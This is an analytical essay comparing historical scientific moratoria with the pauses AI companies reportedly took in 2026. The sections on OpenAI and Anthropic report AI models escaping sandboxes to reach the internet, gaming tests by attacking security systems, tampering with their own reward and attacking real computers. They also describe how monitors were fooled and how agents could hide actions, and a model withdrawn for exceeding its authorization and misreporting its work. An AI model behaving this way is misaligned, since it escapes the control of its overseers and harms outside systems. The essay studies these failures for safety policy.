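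The work stopped and people used the time, but it is much less clear that the pause prevented a disaster, because the hazard Berg feared turned out to be small. The pause may have helped scientists keep the public's trust, though not everywhere. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. Residents like these had no say at Asilomar, where the organisers had deliberately left out ethics and biological weapons.

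Two features of the case don't carry over well to AI. First, the field was small and relied mainly on public money, so a few respected scientists and one funder could hold it back. Berg wrote in a 2008 essay in *Nature* that it is too late for this approach once company scientists dominate a field. Second, biologists could settle the question by running the feared experiment on a small scale with mice, and a bad result would have been survivable. With superintelligence, settling the question might require the experiment that people wanted to avoid.

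### Ten years of not editing babies

In April 2015 a team in Guangzhou reported the first attempt to edit the genes of human embryos. The researchers used embryos that could not have become babies, and only four of the 54 they tested carried the intended change. That December David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, chaired an international summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that laboratory research could go on, but that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society that the proposed use was appropriate.

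Nobody had the job of enforcing this. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but not raised a public alarm. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

Much of the preparation came only after this scandal. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, and the World Health Organization recommended a confidential way to report dangerous or unethical experiments. Either measure might have stopped He Jiankui if it had existed in 2017. It took a crisis to prompt them, and the three years between the summit and the births did little to hasten them.

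In 2019 Berg was among 18 scientists and ethicists who called for a worldwide moratorium of perhaps five years. Each country could then decide for itself, after giving notice and consulting its public. Governments never adopted the plan, but a 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, five of them with exceptions. None of the 96 clearly allowed such pregnancies.

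Researchers did learn things in the meantime that would have mattered to parents. In 2020 a team at Columbia University found that cutting an embryo's DNA often made the embryo lose all or part of a chromosome. Other scientists developed methods that change single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, mostly to treat living patients, whose children would not inherit the change. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease. So a ban on one use of gene editing let medical research continue, which is roughly what Aguirre wants for AI tools.

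There was almost no progress on the other condition, broad agreement. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium. The same year, start-ups began raising money to make embryo editing safe enough to use. One of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million from backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The company said it would study safety before attempting any pregnancy.

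The norm probably prevented some births, and the science improved while it was in place. But ten years after the summit, the people who wanted to wait were asking for another ten years, and the technology was closer to being usable. Nobody had the job of finding out whether society agreed, though a delay that ends when society agrees may need someone to do that.

### A ban that few people wanted to break

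In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult sheep. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans and asked private laboratories to hold off too. His bioethics commission proposed a legal ban that would expire after three to five years so that Congress would have to reconsider it, but Congress never passed a ban.

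Other countries did legislate. In 2001 a British court found a gap in the existing law, and Parliament closed it in under three weeks. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, because governments could not agree about cloning embryos for research. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has verified the birth of a cloned human.

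The ban on cloning people is the best example of a long halt, and people did little during it to make it last. Scientists kept improving the technique in animals, and in 2013 a team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. Hardly anyone tried to work out whether people should ever allow cloned babies. The ban survived because cloning remained dangerous and few people wanted it. In 2018 Chinese scientists had to transfer 79 cloned embryos into 21 female monkeys to get two healthy infants. A country that cloned people would gain no wealth or military power from it, and most infertile couples have better options.

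Supporters of relinquishment can fairly cite cloning as proof that societies sometimes leave a possible technology alone for decades. But the example doesn't show whether they could do the same with a technology expected to give its owner a decisive advantage. It also suggests that a ban can last without anyone preparing for its end. If a safe method of cloning appeared tomorrow, most parliaments would resume the debate roughly where they left it around 2001.

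### Six months that nobody took

The March 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause for six months also proposed how to use the time. The laboratories and independent experts would agree on shared safety rules, and outsiders would check that companies followed them. The letter asked governments to impose the pause if companies refused. According to Roussel and colleagues, more than 30,000 people signed, and about 60% of the public supported the idea in polls.

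No laboratory stopped. One signatory, Elon Musk, announced his own AI company four months later. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so for part of the period a pause would probably have stopped less work than the signatories assumed. An outsider couldn't have told whether a company had agreed to pause or just had a gap in its schedule.

Some of the planned work happened anyway. By the end of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published rules linking a model's abilities to the safeguards it would need. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down partly because it thought its new model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under its rules, the Preparedness Framework. The rules therefore came before the slowdown, the reverse of the order the letter proposed. But each company wrote its own rules and can change them, so they fall far short of shared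 rules with outside checks.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the same institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition with no time limit. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want superintelligence prohibited until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The gene-editing summit set nearly the same two conditions in 2015. Progress on safety is again likely to outpace progress on public support, because researchers can work on safety every day but no one in particular is responsible for public support.

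Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the institute in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this finding. Most people would find that condition reasonable, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they would accept higher prices, slower medical progress or a Chinese lead to see it met. Critics at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, raised the concern about a Chinese lead, citing the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

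### What the companies stopped in 2026

The first real pauses in advanced AI were short, and companies adopted them voluntarily. Most involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Anthropic's latest pause involves pretraining, the longer and more expensive stage that comes first.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
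| Anthropic | Changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | About a month from April | Work resumed with a rebuilt system |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | Resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Some weeks in August | Resumed with new rules for testers |
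| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning on higher-risk tasks | Several weeks in August | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days in September | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November | Still stopped in early December |

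These pauses prove that a leading company can stop valuable work while its rivals carry on, which was in doubt in 2023. They can't show that all the companies would stop together, or that any would stop for a year.

### OpenAI's August repairs and September escape

Two reasons for OpenAI's summer pause were the break-in at Hugging Face and the first signs of Astra's abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment.

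OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company built during that time. Engineers strengthened the isolation of any program that runs model-written code, and added controls so that a single failure of isolation should not be enough to reach the internet. They also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff get an alert and are expected to stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds about 20% to the compute a run needs.

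This is clear evidence that OpenAI used the time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) offers some evidence on whether this helped. Testers gave models extremely hard hacking problems and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI credits Astra's behaviour to several long-running projects, so most of the improvement probably began before the pause. OpenAI also cautioned in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

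A better test came in September, when one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, which the August repairs were supposed to prevent. OpenAI stopped again, this time more widely, and set teams of its own AI agents to break out of its research systems. According to the company's statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws, tightened its network and restarted after 11 days. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

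The second pause therefore showed how much the first had missed. It also benefited others, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, without knowing it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. The fix protected hardly anyone for about seven months, and the extra time did not help until someone looked for flaws.

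On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several more weaknesses that they had found in a trial external review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified this.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI gave up a product it had already built. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, appeared less than two months later. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was the company's first public model to rate "High"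 for the ability to speed up AI development, and that OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters as a result. Users may well have got a better-behaved model by waiting, but the new model was also closer to automating AI research, so the wait did little to postpone the danger that most supporters of delay care about.

### Anthropic's spring cleaning

Anthropic's most informative pause began before any public scandal. By spring 2026, its staff were producing training tasks faster than they could check them. Some tasks were impossible to complete honestly, and others had loopholes that let a model get the reward without doing the work, which can teach it to cheat.

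Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company froze all changes to these tasks for about a month from April and rebuilt the checking system. The company flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and brought them back only after repairing them. At around the same time, roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its delayed product work, and most had met them by early summer.

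Anthropic later tried to measure how much the cleaning had helped. Researchers deliberately trained one of its larger models on 80 real tasks with known loopholes. In simulations, the model then escaped the computer environment meant to contain it, attacked other computers and tampered with its own reward. It behaved much worse than it had before this training, and much worse than several models Anthropic had released.

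Of the pauses discussed here, this one has the evidence closest to a controlled experiment. That evidence shows that flawed tasks can cause serious misbehaviour, so the month spent removing them was probably worthwhile. It doesn't measure how much the month helped, because the experimental model trained only on flawed tasks, whereas they made up perhaps a tenth of Anthropic's ordinary training mixture.

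The spring work was also incomplete, because Anthropic had concentrated on training and its own systems and paid too little attention to tests run by other organisations. Its models reached real computers during such tests because an outside partner had left an internet connection open. When Anthropic halted these tests in the summer, it wrote rules for its partners, who must now check that the test environment is sealed, make sure each problem has a legitimate solution, tell the model plainly what is forbidden, and watch it in real time. None of these precautions required new science, and Anthropic could have asked for them all in April had anyone thought of them.

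### Does safety work gain from time?

Extra time improved Anthropic's understanding of its own incidents. On 30 July the company described them as closer to operational failures, in which its models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that account after a longer investigation, in which researchers reran the models from points in the middle of each incident with the evidence altered. When they made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing its task.

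The first search had also been too quick. It covered about 141,000 records and missed an incident from January. A second search, of about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious. A company acting on the July diagnosis alone would have sealed the internet connection without changing the model's motives.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic suspects that better training tasks explain the improvement and has some experimental support for this, but it found no single root cause. It does not attribute the improvement to the pauses. A 30% rate is still far from safe, since companies run tests like these many thousands of times.

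However, better models can make oversight harder. Anthropic checked whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor too. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour, though. OpenAI likewise warned that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and that nobody can assume safety will keep pace. If so, developers may be less able to see what their models are doing after a year in which capabilities also advance.

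How much AI adds to safety research depends on the task. OpenAI's agents found serious security flaws in 11 days, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. Security flaws are easy to confirm because someone can use them to break in, but it is much harder to confirm whether a model has good motives, as Anthropic's revised diagnosis shows. Plan A relies on AIs to do both kinds of work, and the pauses of 2026 provide good evidence only that they can do security work.

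### Six weeks, as far as anyone can tell

In August, Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. But by the end of November, it had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted better security and alignment than it had.

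UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the pause. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 other employees are following. The company has fixed over 18,000 security weaknesses and moved sensitive training onto isolated computers. Smaller research projects continue, which will recover some of the lost time. If Amodei isn't satisfied in January, the delay will continue.

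Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, argues that a six-week pause in pretraining is long because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is about half the lead. It looks much shorter next to the many years that Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it would take to make the risk very small. Lifland thinks a delay that long would probably require a deal with China.

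Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened. Outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the new one, and the company will decide when it is ready. The critic still believes there was a delay, because Anthropic had already told investors in October to expect one of more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. But the delay affected a product that customers had not yet seen, while new products kept arriving, including two models on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading.

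The criticism is fair, though it applies more to the evidence that the work was done than to the work itself. The staff transfers and repairs could be real and useful even if nobody can audit the calendar. An outside evaluator with the access METR had in the autumn could check most of them.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei treats alignment as a matter of operational excellence and asserts without much argument that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. Fixing 18,000 weaknesses is excellent operations, but if the remaining problem is that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right aims, a company could fix every one of them and be no nearer to solving it.

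### Turning pauses into rules

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but safety research is exempt. The wait is meant to slow the process in which each AI helps build a better one. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference between the two waiting periods to competitive pressure.

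If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would cover about 12% of each cycle, and a 90-day wait about 75%. Even during the longer wait, research could continue because staff could still use the previous model, losing only the new model's improvements. The rule would therefore have the most effect when each model is much better than the last, but that is also when a company would be most tempted to mislabel its capability research as safety research.

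Amodei's other proposals would require companies to assess risks before each round of training as well as before release, and to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. They would also let a regulator block a model that was too dangerous. On the same day, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. OpenAI added that it had lost ground to competitors because of its September pause.

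In August OpenAI had also asked California to extend SB 53, its law on advanced AI, to require companies to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing as well as after release. This would make one of the safeguards from OpenAI's own summer pause a legal duty. In the Asilomar case, a voluntary halt similarly became a condition of public funding in just under two years. The biologists had one main funder who could set the terms, but AI companies get their money from customers and investors, so legislators would have to set them. In early December 2026, Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's ceiling were still proposals.
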